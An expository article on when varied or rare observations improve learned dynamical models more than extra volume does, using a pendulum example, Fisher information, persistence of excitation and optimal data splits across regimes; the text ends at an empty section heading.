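# Training-data diversity versus volume: when a few observations of rare conditions matter more than many common ones

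## What it means to add more data, and what it means to add more varied data

Researchers fit a learned dynamical model to observations of a changing system so that it can predict the system's next state from its present one. Weather forecasters, hydrologists, chemists and robot builders use such models. Researchers can add more observations of conditions already in the data, or observations of conditions the data lacks. The two affect the model differently, and the difference matters most when the important conditions are rare.

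### A pendulum in a hallway

For example, a camera might run all day in a hallway, filming a weight that hangs on a light rigid rod. Draughts and passers-by keep the weight swinging within a few degrees of vertical. Very occasionally, someone shoves it hard, and it swings high or goes over the top.

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. For the pendulum that means two numbers, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, because a photograph of the weight at its lowest point leaves open which way it is moving and how fast. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that the system passes through from one starting point. The rule behind every trajectory here is

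dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω + u

where g is gravity, L the rod's length, c the friction and u any outside push. A learned model usually has to reproduce the effect of this rule from examples alone. Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026), in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*, train neural networks for exactly this job: the network maps the state at one time step to the state at the next, and feeding each output back in as the new input carries the prediction as far forward as anyone likes.

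A *regime* is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in the same kind of way. A pendulum swinging gently is in one regime. At 10 degrees, sin θ and θ (in radians) differ by half a percent, so the pull back towards the centre is very nearly proportional to the angle. At 170 degrees, treating the pull as proportional to the angle overstates it seventeenfold. Going over the top is another regime, which a frictionless pendulum 28 centimetres long enters only if the weight passes the bottom at more than about 3.3 metres a second. A *rare regime* is one that makes up a small share of the observations, however important it is.

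Left alone, the hallway pendulum always ends up hanging still. That resting state is its *attractor*, the set of states a system settles into, and the *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which it settles there. If a small motor applies a steady twist and friction is low, the pendulum can have two attractors, one where the weight hangs at a tilt and one where it spins without end. The starting state determines which one it reaches, so a camera could film the tilted pendulum for a year without recording a spin. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that even a damped, driven pendulum often has several coexisting attractors.

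The *deployment distribution* is how often each condition occurs where the model is used. Hard swings might make up one frame in a hundred in the hallway, but thirty in a hundred in a science museum full of children. *Coverage* is how far the training set contains the conditions the deployed model will meet. The kind of condition has to be specified, since a training set can cover the angles well and the pushes badly.

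Combinations of variables matter too. The camera may have recorded the weight at 60 degrees, pausing at the top of a swing, and at 3 metres a second, passing the bottom, but never at 60 degrees while moving at 3 metres a second. That state is *out of distribution*, because the training set contains nothing like it in the combination of variables that governs what happens next. A new coat of paint in the hallway would not make a state out of distribution, because paint has no effect on the swing. To test how a model performs on out-of-distribution states, researchers can create a *held-out regime*, which they remove from training and use only for testing, as one team did with strong cyclones in the training record of a weather model.

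### Volume and diversity

*Volume* is the number of observations in a training set. *Diversity* is how many distinct states, settings, inputs or systems those observations come from.

The plainest thing to vary is the starting state: release the pendulum at 10 degrees, then at 90, then at 170. Experimenters can also change a parameter, such as the rod's length or the stiffness of the bearing. They can change the outside inputs, and here the algebra shows why volume is no substitute. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LEON*, a study of prediction for robot arms, write the motion of a mechanical system as

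ds/dt = f₀(s) + u₁f₁(s) + u₂f₂(s) + …

where s is the state, f₀ is what the system does by itself and each control u multiplies its own fixed response f. If u₁ is zero throughout the record, f₁ never enters the data, and a million further frames leave it exactly as unknown as before. Finally, the observations can come from other systems or places altogether. *Learning clusters of partially observed linear dynamical systems* (2025) treats the length of each trajectory and the number of systems observed as separate resources, on the ground that many machines may share a few modes of operation.

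In practice, volume and diversity tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor drones, scores a dataset on its spread of states and actions, the richness of its transitions and its range of physical parameters. As the dataset grew, its score rose and the prediction error fell. Because volume and diversity increased together, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

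Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*, varied the number of trajectories while keeping the total number of observations at 400. Their main test system was a particle moving without friction in a two-dimensional well. They used 400 trajectories with one observation each, then 200 with two, and so on down to 25 with sixteen. With the more accurate of their two fitting schemes, the error rose steadily as the number of trajectories fell. The cruder scheme had a large error of its own, which mostly hid the effect. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for models of interacting groups, where extra time points could not fully make up for too few independent runs.

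Wang and colleagues got a different result with the Lorenz system, three equations whose chaotic solutions loop around two lobes, switching between them irregularly. They trained networks on 1 to 100 trajectories, each 100, 400 or 800 steps long. As the total number of samples grew, all three lengths converged on a similar error, so a few long trajectories did about as well as many short ones.

The two results are compatible because a longer trajectory does not always reach new conditions. A chaotic trajectory wanders over the whole attractor, so later stretches provide new samples. A frictionless particle keeps its initial energy, so a frictionless pendulum released at 10 degrees will never reach 11, however long it is recorded. The longest runs of Hu and colleagues were also only sixteen steps. Göring and colleagues make the related point that one sufficiently long trajectory is enough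 to specify the behaviour on the attractor when a system has only one, but not when it has several.

A large number of trajectories does not guarantee diversity either. In another test, Wang and colleagues again used 100 trajectories and 80,000 samples, but chose starting points that kept the training data almost entirely within one lobe. They checked how well the network captured the system's response to small disturbances. The error was low in the lobe it had trained on and grew towards the other.

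### Why a time series overstates its own size

At ten frames a second, the hallway camera takes 10,000 frames in about seventeen minutes, and each is nearly a copy of the one before. The *effective sample size* of a set of correlated observations is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For some purposes, the effective sample size of these 10,000 frames is very small.

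Suppose somebody wants the average amplitude of the swing, which drifts slowly as draughts come and go. Let r be the correlation between one reading and the next, and suppose the correlation between readings k steps apart is r to the power k. Statisticians call this a first-order autocorrelated series. For n independent readings with variance σ², the variance of the mean is σ²/n. For a long correlated series it is

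(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

and so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With n = 10,000 and r = 0.99, the effective number of readings is 10,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 50. According to *effective sample size*, a reference page for the statistical software Stan, the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective number. The error in the average amplitude is therefore about fourteen times larger than it would be with 10,000 independent readings. The documentation for NCL's *equiv_sample_size*, a function for climate data, lists a positive r and at least 50 readings as requirements. The formula would also be wrong for the pendulum's raw angle, because the pendulum swings from side to side and the correlation between readings doesn't fade steadily.

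Doubling the frame rate doubles n, but it also raises r from 0.99 to about 0.995, so the effective number stays at 50. Filming for twice as long doubles it to 100. Morris and Ebey (1984), in *An Interesting Property of the Sample Mean under a First-Order Autoregressive Model*, showed that taking more readings, equally spaced, within a fixed interval can even make their plain average slightly worse.

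Autocorrelation can reduce the effective sample size of real records just as severely. *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, a lesson in climate statistics, analyzes 160 seasonal averages of air temperature from 1980 to 2019. Their autocorrelation is r = 0.91, so they carry about as much information as 7 independent values. Accounting for this widens the margin of error on the warming trend from 0.021 to 0.146 degrees per decade.

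The same discount applies to estimates of averages and trends, but not automatically to a learned dynamical model. Such a model has to estimate the step from one state to the next, and each step can bring new information even when the states barely change. In the simplest case, where each reading is r times the last plus fresh noise, the standard error of a least-squares estimate of r is about √((1 − r²)/n). For the 10,000 readings above, that is 0.0014, the same as for 10,000 independent pairs with the same spread and noise, even though those readings count as only 50 independent ones for estimating the mean.

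Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove a much more general version. After an initial stretch of data (the "burn-in"), least-squares fitting on correlated observations achieves the same rate of error as on independent ones. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) obtains a comparable result for data from many trajectories, where the error falls with the total number of steps, not a discounted number. However, Ziemann and Tu assume that the model can represent the true rule, and they cite earlier work showing that without this assumption the discount is unavoidable in the worst case.

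The error in Ziemann and Tu's theorem is an average over new data from the same process, weighted by how often the process visits each kind of state. Rare states get little weight, so a model can comfortably meet the guarantee and still do poorly on hard swings.

### Overall error and regime error

*Regime error* is a model's average error within one regime. The overall error is the average of the regime errors, weighted by how often each regime occurs. With two regimes that occur in shares p₁ and p₂, and regime errors e₁ and e₂,

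overall error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂.

Here are two invented models of the hallway pendulum, with errors in degrees:

| | Error in gentle swings | Error in hard swings | Overall, 1% hard swings | Overall, 30% hard swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.149 | 1.57 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.130 | 2.44 |

In the hallway, both models look excellent, with an overall error of about a seventh of a degree, even though each is off by several degrees when the pendulum swings hard. Model B scores better overall despite being much worse on hard swings. In the museum, the same models rank the other way around because hard swings are more common there. The ranking reverses once hard swings exceed only about 1.6 percent of frames.

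Reporting the error for each regime separately keeps the common regime from swamping the rare one in the average, but the rare regime may still have too few independent examples. One percent of 10,000 frames is 100 frames of hard swinging. If they all come from a single ten-second shove, they are one trajectory, and their error is weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

### When a few rare observations are worth more

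Whether ten hard shoves would improve the model more than another month of gentle swinging depends on what the shoves reveal, how the model applies what it learns in one regime to another, and what the model is for.

A hard shove is informative because it takes the weight to angles where the proportional rule fails, and to speeds at which air resistance may behave differently than in a gentle swing. Rarity alone is not enough, since a shove that the camera records only as a blur is just as rare and adds almost nothing.

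How much data from new conditions can add depends on the model. *Physics-based polynomial neural networks for one-shot learning of dynamical systems* (2020) tries to predict a real pendulum's motion from new starting angles, using one five-second recording at ten frames a second. This is reasonable because the method starts from the textbook equation, with the rod's length wrongly entered as 30 centimetres instead of 28. Since the length is the same at every angle, correcting it from a gentle swing also corrects the prediction for a hard one. A general-purpose network has no such equation linking gentle swings to hard ones.

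Models with some physical structure built in fall between these extremes. In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) split a system's energy into a part for motion and a part for position, and build each from small functions that they reuse across the system. They tested models on six frictionless systems, including a pendulum, at energies outside the training range. Theirs generalized more reliably than the rival models, which lost accuracy. They explain that an unfamiliar state may consist of familiar pieces. This would help predict the hallway pendulum's motion at 60 degrees and 3 metres a second, because the camera has recorded that angle and that speed separately. It would help much less at 170 degrees if the weight has never been near that angle.

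Which data to add depends on the model's purpose. Someone who wants it to keep time by the gentle swing can ignore the shoves and should probably buy the extra month of film. But if the model has to warn them before the weight hits the ceiling lamp, they need examples of the shoves, and the overall error hardly matters.

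## How much a single observation can teach

Researchers who fit a model by least squares can calculate, before they take a measurement, how much it will improve the model. The improvement depends on where the observation lies, how noisy it is and which formula the model uses.

### From least squares to Fisher information

Suppose a model has one unknown number θ, and each observation y follows

y = θf(x) + noise

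where x is the state, f is a known function and the noise has standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of θ, the value that makes the squared errors smallest, is Σf(x)y / Σf(x)². Substituting the first equation for y shows that this estimate misses the true θ by Σf(x)·noise / Σf(x)². If the noise is independent from one observation to the next, the variance of that error is

σ² / Σf(x)².

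The reciprocal, Σf(x)²/σ², is the *Fisher information* about θ. Each observation adds one term, its squared sensitivity to θ divided by the noise variance. Repeating an observation n times adds the same term n times, so information grows in proportion to n and the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) shrinks only as 1/√n. Taking an observation at a different x can add far more information than repeating it. If f(x) = x³, for example, an observation twice as far from zero provides 2⁶ = 64 times the information.

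With several unknowns, f(x) becomes a list of sensitivities, one for each parameter, and the information becomes a matrix:

F = (1/σ²) Σ f(x)f(x)ᵀ.

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, give this formula and note that the inverse of F is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimate. The diagonal of that inverse holds the variance of each estimated parameter. The calculation needs all of F because two parameters can have nearly the same effect on the data, and then the observations can hardly separate them.

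Fitting a straight line is the simplest case. *Fisher Matrix for Beginners* (Wittman, 2025) shows that two readings at x₁ and x₂ give the slope a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(x₁ − x₂)². If the readings are at −1 and 1, each with noise σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.005. Adding a third reading at 0 leaves the variance unchanged, while adding one at 1 lowers it to 0.00375. Moving the original two readings to −2 and 2 would lower it to 0.00125 without an extra reading.

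The *leverage* of a state measures how far it lies from the bulk of the data, in the terms that matter to the model:

h(x) = f(x)ᵀ (Σ f(x)f(x)ᵀ)⁻¹ f(x)

where the sum runs over the training set. The variance of the model's prediction at x is σ²h(x), so leverage can also serve as a score of coverage. Within the training set, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, which makes the average very small when there are many observations. Adding an observation at x cuts the variance of the prediction there from σ²h to σ²h/(1 + h). Where h is tiny this is almost no change, but where h is huge the variance collapses to about σ².

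### One observation against 2.5 billion

In a simple example, a system in state x moves to ax + bx³ plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. An experimenter sets x, records the next state and resets the system, so the observations are independent. The common regime is x between −0.1 and 0.1, and the experimenter has 10,000 observations spread evenly across it.

The sensitivities are x for a and x³ for b, so the information matrix needs only three sums. Here Σx² is 33.3, Σx⁴ is 0.2 and Σx⁶ is 0.00143. Inverting the matrix gives

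variance of b = σ² / (Σx⁶ − (Σx⁴)²/Σx²).

The subtraction removes the part of the cubic curve that a straight line can fit, which is 84 percent of it over so narrow a range. What remains is 0.000229, so the variance is 0.01/0.000229, or about 44, and the standard error of b is 6.6. The experimenter can't tell the sign of b unless b is very large. Nobody would notice this in the common regime, where the predictions have a standard error of at most 0.003, but at x = 2 the same model's predictions have a standard error of 53.

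Adding one observation at x = 2 contributes 4 to Σx², 16 to Σx⁴ and 64 to Σx⁶. This raises the quantity under σ² from 0.000229 to 57 and lowers the standard error of b to 0.013. Each common observation adds only 0.0000000229 to the same quantity, so matching the distant one would take about 2.5 billion of them, or almost eight years of recording at ten frames a second.

| Training data | Standard error of b | Standard error of the prediction at x = 2 |
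|---|---|---|
| 10,000 common observations | 6.6 | 53 |
| 20,000 common observations | 4.7 | 37 |
| 10,000 spread over −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 common, one at x = 2 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 common, two at x = 2 | 0.0099 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 common, 100 at x = 2 | 0.0045 | 0.010 |

Repeating the rare observation soon becomes less useful. A reading at x = 2 measures only the combination 2a + 8b, so the experimenter needs an estimate of a from the common data to work out b. However many readings they take at x = 2, the standard error of b will not fall below about 0.0043 unless they also learn more about a. The common observations are therefore still necessary, because without them a single reading at x = 2 would identify neither parameter.

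An experimenter who can choose every state from the start does even better. Huan and colleagues describe several criteria for choosing the states. A-optimal designs minimize the average variance of the parameters, D-optimal designs minimize the volume of the region of uncertainty around them, and E-optimal designs minimize the variance in the worst-determined direction. For any of these criteria, an optimal design for a model with p parameters needs at most p(p + 1)/2 distinct states, or three in the cubic example. If the goal is to estimate only b, and x can go up to 2, the best plan is to take a third of the readings at x = 2 and the rest at x = 1. Three readings placed this way, with no common data, give b a standard error of 0.029. Matching that would take about 525 million common observations.

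### When the reading or the formula is wrong

The 2.5 billion figure depends on the distant reading being sound. If a faulty sensor puts that reading off by 1, the estimate of b moves by 0.125, more than nine times its supposed standard error. The residuals (the gaps between the fitted curve and the data) will not reveal the fault, because the curve bends to pass within four millionths of the bad reading. The same fault in a common reading would move the estimate by at most about a quarter of its much larger standard error.

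The best reason to take a second reading at x = 2 is to check the first. The second reading reduces the standard error only a little, but if the two differ by 1 when noise alone would typically separate them by 0.14, the experimenter knows that something is wrong. A third reading would probably show which of the two to distrust.

Random noise does much less damage. Even if the distant reading has a hundred times the usual noise, it brings the standard error of b down from 6.6 to 1.2, provided the experimenter knows about the noise and weights the reading accordingly.

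The cubic formula also has to be right. Suppose the true rule is sin x, the shape of gravity's pull on the pendulum. Near zero it is almost exactly x − x³/6, so b should be −0.167. With 10,000 common observations and one at x = 2, the fit instead settles around −0.136, a compromise between the readings near zero and the one at x = 2. At x = 1 it is off by only 0.02, still far better than with no distant reading. At x = 3 the model predicts −0.68, but the true value is 0.14. The calculated standard error there is only 0.34, because the Fisher information accounts for noise but not for a wrong formula. The three-reading design would be worse at exposing the mistake, because its readings cover only two distinct states, and a curve with two free parameters can fit those perfectly, apart from noise.

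A lookup table, the opposite of a fixed formula, stores a separate average for each small range of x. One reading at x = 2 fills in a cell that no number of common observations could fill, but it doesn't improve the estimate in any other cell, such as the one for x = 1. Neural networks presumably fall somewhere between the table and the cubic, and the Fisher calculation for the cubic can't be used to determine where.

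Prior knowledge makes the rare reading less valuable. Wittman shows that the experimenter can add this knowledge to the information matrix as if it came from another experiment. If theory already gives b to within 0.01, the reading at x = 2 narrows the uncertainty only to 0.008.

### Inputs that stir every mode

Engineers who identify systems from data usually choose the inputs and let the states follow. They often work with a linear system,

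x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x holds n state variables, u holds m inputs, and the matrices A and B are unknown. Every motion of such a system is a combination of a few independent patterns, its *modes*. Two identical pendulums joined by a spring can swing together or against each other. In a record where they always swing together, the spring never stretches, so the record contains nothing about its stiffness. *Persistence of excitation* is the condition that the inputs stir every mode.

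For data without noise, the test is a matter of counting. Write each state and the input applied at that moment as one column of n + m numbers. In van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, the data determine A and B uniquely if and only if

rank [X₋ ; U₋] = n + m

where X₋ holds the states, U₋ holds the inputs beneath them, and the rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. A million columns fail if they all lie in fewer than n + m dimensions.

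The condition involves the states, which the engineer does not choose directly. Willems's fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and coworkers published in 2005, replaces it with a condition on the inputs alone. Take every stretch of K consecutive inputs in the record and make each one a column of a matrix H_K(u), known as a Hankel matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order K if

rank H_K(u) = mK.

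The order of an input sequence is the largest K for which no fixed linear equation holds for every run of K consecutive inputs. A constant input has order 1, however long it lasts. The repeating input 1, 0, −1, 0 has order 2, because each value is the negative of the value two steps earlier.

The lemma applies to controllable systems, meaning those that some sequence of inputs can steer to any state. As Cao and Wang (2025), in *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals*, state it, if the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then

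rank [H₁(x) ; H_L(u)] = n + mL

where H₁(x) holds the state at the start of each stretch. Moreover, any trajectory of L steps that the system could ever follow, with states x̄ and inputs ū, is a weighted sum of stretches already in the record:

[x̄ ; ū] = [H_L(x) ; H_L(u)] g

for some list of weights g. One sufficiently varied record therefore contains the whole behaviour of a linear system. To recover A and B, it is enough to take L = 1, so the input needs order n + 1.

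A gently swinging pendulum is close to linear, with two state variables and one input, so it needs an input of order 3. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 qualifies because its three runs of three consecutive values are linearly independent. Without noise, five time steps with a single tap in the middle would completely identify how the pendulum behaves in gentle swings. A motor that twists the pendulum back and forth in a pure sine wave supplies only order 2. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) shows that, for systems with one input and one output, an order that falls short in this way generally leaves some starting states from which the data are not informative enough. Friction makes this worse for the pendulum by bringing its motion into step with the motor. After that, the states and inputs span only two of the three dimensions, however long the recording continues.

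Rank is a yes-or-no test, but with noisy data, how well observations determine the parameters is a matter of degree. The 10,000 common observations in the cubic example pass the test because x and x³ are not proportional, yet they leave b with a standard error of 6.6. For noisy data, Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, define persistence of excitation as a positive definite Fisher information matrix, which means that the data provide some information about every combination of parameters. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue sets the minimum amount. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, objects to heavy reliance on Willems's lemma because it concerns noise-free linear systems of known dimension and its bearing on many real control problems is unclear.

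### Why a good controller can spoil the data

Factories, aircraft and power grids produce enormous amounts of data, but mostly while a controller holds them steady. If the controller sets the input in fixed proportion to the state, u = Kx, then each row of input data is a linear combination of the rows of state data. Cao and Wang use this example to show that the rank cannot exceed n, the number of state variables, so the data fail the rank test however long the record is.

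A system with one state and one input illustrates the problem. Let the true system be x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which grows by 20 percent a step without control, and let the controller apply u(t) = −0.7x(t). The recorded state then halves at each step. If an engineer fits the model x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), the data determine only a − 0.7b, so a = 0.5 and b = 0 fit perfectly, as do a = 1.9 and b = 2. An engineer who believed the first pair would conclude that the controller does nothing and switch it off, and the state would start to grow. Random disturbances to the state would not help, because the input would still be exactly −0.7 times the state.

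*Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes a distillation column in which operators return some of the condensed liquid to the top (the "reflux") to make the product purer. In data from the running plant, higher reflux went with lower purity, because the operators and the controller raised the reflux whenever purity dropped. A model fitted to these records could therefore learn that reflux lowers purity. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes that identifying a model of electrical loads is not feasible when the feedback is constant and there is no outside disturbance.

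Adding a small random signal d to the controller's output makes it possible to estimate a and b separately. In the example above, the standard error of b becomes the noise level divided by the square root of Σd². With noise of 0.1 and a signal of typical size 0.01, a record of 10,000 steps gives a standard error of 0.1, small enough to rule out b = 0. Switching between two settings of the controller would also work, since each setting gives a different equation for a and b.

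Cao and Wang note, however, that sustained probing may be unsafe in chemical reactors and power converters, and can wear out robots. They prove that several short runs can replace a long one. If the Hankel matrices of the runs, set side by side, have full rank, the data are collectively exciting even when no single run is.

Some purposes also need less than a complete model. Van Waarde and colleagues give a two-step record of a system with two state variables. It starts at (0, 0), a push of 1 takes it to (1, 0), and with no further push it moves to (0, 1). Both steps start with the second variable at zero, so its effect on the next state is unknown and infinitely many systems fit the data. But all of them are controllable, so the engineer knows that the real one is too. They also prove that data can be enough to design a stabilizing controller without being enough to identify the system.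 For the standard problem of controlling a system at the lowest quadratic cost, the data requirement is essentially the same as for identification.

### The shortest experiment

Persistence of excitation guarantees that a system can be identified, but it can require more data than necessary. In *The shortest experiment for linear system identification*, Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda (2024) look for the smallest number of samples needed. They use the outputs so far to choose each input so that it raises the rank of the data, and they stop as soon as only one system fits the data.

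One example system has 80 inputs, 10 outputs, 100 state variables and a lag of 20, where the lag is roughly the number of successive outputs needed to work out the system's state. The experimenter knows only that there are at most 150 state variables and that the lag is at most 100. An experiment based on Willems's lemma has to allow for the worst case, which requires an input of order 251 and therefore at least 250 + 80 × 251 = 20,330 samples. The step-by-step procedure needs 5,850.

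Most of that saving comes from the stopping rule rather than from clever inputs. Camlibel and colleagues remark that randomly chosen inputs would also, with high probability, produce an informative experiment of the minimum length. The stopping rule matters because the minimum depends on the unknown system, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. Given what the experimenter knows at the start, no choice of inputs could identify this system with fewer than 5,850 samples.

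One poorly chosen input can still ruin a record of minimum length. In a smaller example with three state variables and two inputs, the procedure finishes after 14 samples. Moving the thirteenth input from the second channel to the first lowers the data matrix's rank from 11 to 10, and the data are no longer enough to identify the system. These results assume noise-free data, where each sample either raises the rank by one or leaves it unchanged.

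### When the best input is no better than a random one

For noisy linear systems, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, calculate how much a carefully designed input can improve on random noise. They assume that the learner has to pick the true system from a list of candidates with an error probability of at most δ. The average power of the input may not exceed γ².

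With two candidates, the learner tells them apart by their predictions for the next state. Let U be the whole sequence of inputs. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues construct a matrix W such that UᵀWU is the total squared difference, relative to the noise, that the inputs create between the two sets of predictions. Each eigenvalue of W is the difference that one pattern of inputs creates per unit of energy. The best input puts all its energy into the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Random input of equal strength in every direction spreads its energy over all the patterns and achieves the average, λ_mean. The number of time steps T then has to satisfy

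γ²Tλ_max + N ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) for the best input,

γ²Tλ_mean + N ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) for random input,

where N is the contribution of the system's own noise, which also stirs the state. If that contribution is small, the best input reduces the minimum number of steps by a factor of λ_max/λ_mean. If all the eigenvalues are equal, it gains nothing.

The example starts with a system of two state variables and one input. At each step, the second variable takes the value of the input, and the first becomes 0.1 times the second variable's previous value. The rival candidate is identical except that it uses 0.2 instead of 0.1. Their predictions therefore differ by 0.1 times the second variable's previous value, and each unit of input energy adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared difference, regardless of when the learner applies it. Every eigenvalue of W is therefore 0.01, and planned input cannot do better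 than random input.

They then add d more state variables, each with its own input. These variables behave the same under both candidates, so exciting them doesn't help tell the candidates apart. The best input puts no power into them and needs exactly as many steps as before. Random input spreads its power over d + 1 channels, only one of which is informative, so λ_mean is λ_max/(d + 1). With nine extra variables, λ_max is ten times λ_mean.

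The noise term can greatly reduce that gap. In this example, noise of variance 1 disturbs the second variable regardless of the input, adding 0.01 at every step. With ten channels and an input power of 100, each step contributes 1.01 under the best input and 0.11 under random input, a ratio of about nine. With an input power of 1, the contributions are 0.02 and 0.011, a ratio of less than two.

Simulations in the same paper follow this pattern. When four candidate systems differed only in a few specific entries, random input did much worse than designed input. When 20 alternatives were generated at random around the true system, designed input still did better, but by a much smaller margin. Designed input helps most when the learner is unsure about a few details and already knows the rest.

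Another obstacle is that the best input depends on the system the learner is trying to identify. A truly optimal design requires knowing the system's response in advance, which would make the experiment unnecessary (*The explicit constraint force method for optimal experimental design*, 2026). The usual solution is to work in stages. In *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, Ito and Proutiere (2026) begin with random input of equal power in every channel, make a rough estimate of the system, and then redistribute the power to strengthen the direction in which the state varies least. They prove that, when the learner needs high accuracy and confidence, this method uses a number of samples within a constant factor of the minimum for any method with zero-mean inputs.

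These gains are much smaller than the 2.5 billion in the cubic example because the comparison is at equal power and the systems are linear. In a linear system, a distant state follows the same rule as a near one and differs only in giving a stronger signal. If the rule were just ax, one reading at x = 2 would give as much information as 1,200 common readings because it has 1,200 times the energy of one. At equal total energy, the two kinds of reading would therefore be equally informative. The cubic term grows faster than the energy does. Eight readings at x = 2 use slightly less energy than the 10,000 common ones, but each gives more information about b than all 10,000 together.

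## How training divides its effort between common and rare regimes

When the true rule was a sine, the fitted cubic was a compromise between the readings near zero and the one at x = 2. Any model that can't fit every regime exactly has to compromise in this way. Training usually minimizes the average error over all observations, so the compromise favors the regimes with the most data.

### Each regime counts by its share

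Like the overall error, the average training error weights each regime by its share of the observations, so doubling the data in every regime leaves the weights unchanged.

For example, a model might predict the hallway pendulum's next angle and then add one constant correction, m. Gentle swings need a correction of 0 degrees and hard swings need 1 degree. If hard swings make up 1 percent of the data, the average squared error is

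0.99m² + 0.01(1 − m)²

which is smallest at m = 0.01. The hard swings are still off by 0.99 degrees, and a billion more frames in the same proportions would not change that. With equal shares, m would be 0.5.

A more flexible model could use a separate correction for each regime. The best corrections are then 0 and 1 whatever the regimes' shares, but the shares still affect how fast training reaches those values. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each correction in the direction that lowers the average error, in proportion to the correction's effect on that average. By the time it has removed 99 percent of the error in the common regime's correction, it has removed less than 5 percent of the error in the rare regime's correction.

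The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that training weather models on mean squared error favours overall skill over skill on rare events.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Even a model that can fit every regime without losing accuracy in another needs enough observations of the rare ones. Suppose the error in each regime is one over the square root of the number of observations in it. If 100 of 10,000 observations are rare, the error is 0.10 in the rare regime and about 0.01 in the common one.

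Halving the error in the rare regime takes 300 more rare observations, for a total of 400. If new data arrive in the old proportions, getting those 300 means collecting 30,000 observations, of which 29,700 are common. The larger dataset also halves the error in the common regime, which may be worth having. But even though the rare regime has a weight of only 1 percent in the overall error, adding 300 rare observations lowers that error by 0.0005, compared with 0.00015 for 300 common ones.

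The best split depends on three quantities. Let w_r be how much regime r matters, meaning how often the model meets it in use times the cost of an error there. Let c_r be how hard the regime is to learn, and a the rate at which error falls with data. The total to minimize is

Σ w_r c_r / n_r^a

with the sum of the n_r fixed. One more observation in regime r lowers this total by about a·w_r c_r / n_r^(1+a). If that gain is larger in one regime than in another, moving an observation across improves the total, so at the best split the gains are equal. Therefore

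n_r is proportional to (w_r c_r)^(1/(1+a)).

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for any groups in a dataset. In the example a is 1/2, so the exponent is 2/3. If the regimes are equally hard and the model is used in the rare one 1 percent of the time, the ratio of rare to common observations should be (0.01/0.99)^(2/3) = 0.047, or a rare share of about 4.5 percent. If errors in the rare regime count 100 times as much, the ratio becomes (1/0.99)^(2/3), and the rare share is about half.

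| Rare share of 10,000 observations | Error in rare regime | Error in common regime | Overall error | Overall error, rare errors costing 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.0101 | 0.0109 | 0.110 |
| 4.5% | 0.047 | 0.0102 | 0.0106 | 0.057 |
| 50% | 0.014 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.028 |

Raising the rare regime's share from 1 to 4.5 percent barely changes the overall error but more than halves the error in the rare regime. Rolf and colleagues found the same pattern in real datasets, where the overall error was nearly flat over a wide range of splits while each group's error varied a lot. Someone who cares about the rare regime can therefore often favour it without raising the average error much.

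### When regimes share structure

Data from one regime can also help with another, as with the length of the pendulum's rod. Rolf and colleagues allow for this with a term that depends on the total number of observations:

error in regime r = c_r/n_r^a + s_r/n^b + d_r

where s_r measures the error that comes from shared structure, b is the rate at which it falls, and d_r is the error that no amount of data removes.

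Suppose half of the 0.10 error in the example comes from shared structure, and this half falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the total amount of data. Then adding 300 rare observations reduces the error only to 0.074, and halving it takes about 4,000 more rare observations instead of 300. Adding 30,000 observations in the old proportions still halves it. The best split is unchanged because the shared term depends only on the total, but a poor split raises the error less, and if nothing is specific to a regime, every split is equally good.

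Groups vary widely in how much structure they share. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, none of them about dynamics. When a network classified pictures by whether they showed something that travels by air or by land, the errors on animals and on vehicles each fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of training examples from that group, and the total number of examples hardly mattered. The total mattered more for book reviews in two genres. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, which made the formula hard to fit.

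Estimating the best split in advance is also difficult. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, then used it to choose the split for a larger set that would minimize error in the worse-off genre. On average, this worked better than giving the genres equal shares or keeping their natural shares. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from 0.002 percent to 82 percent. The formula is probably more reliable for showing which way to shift the split than for setting exact shares.

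### Reweighting, repeating and discarding

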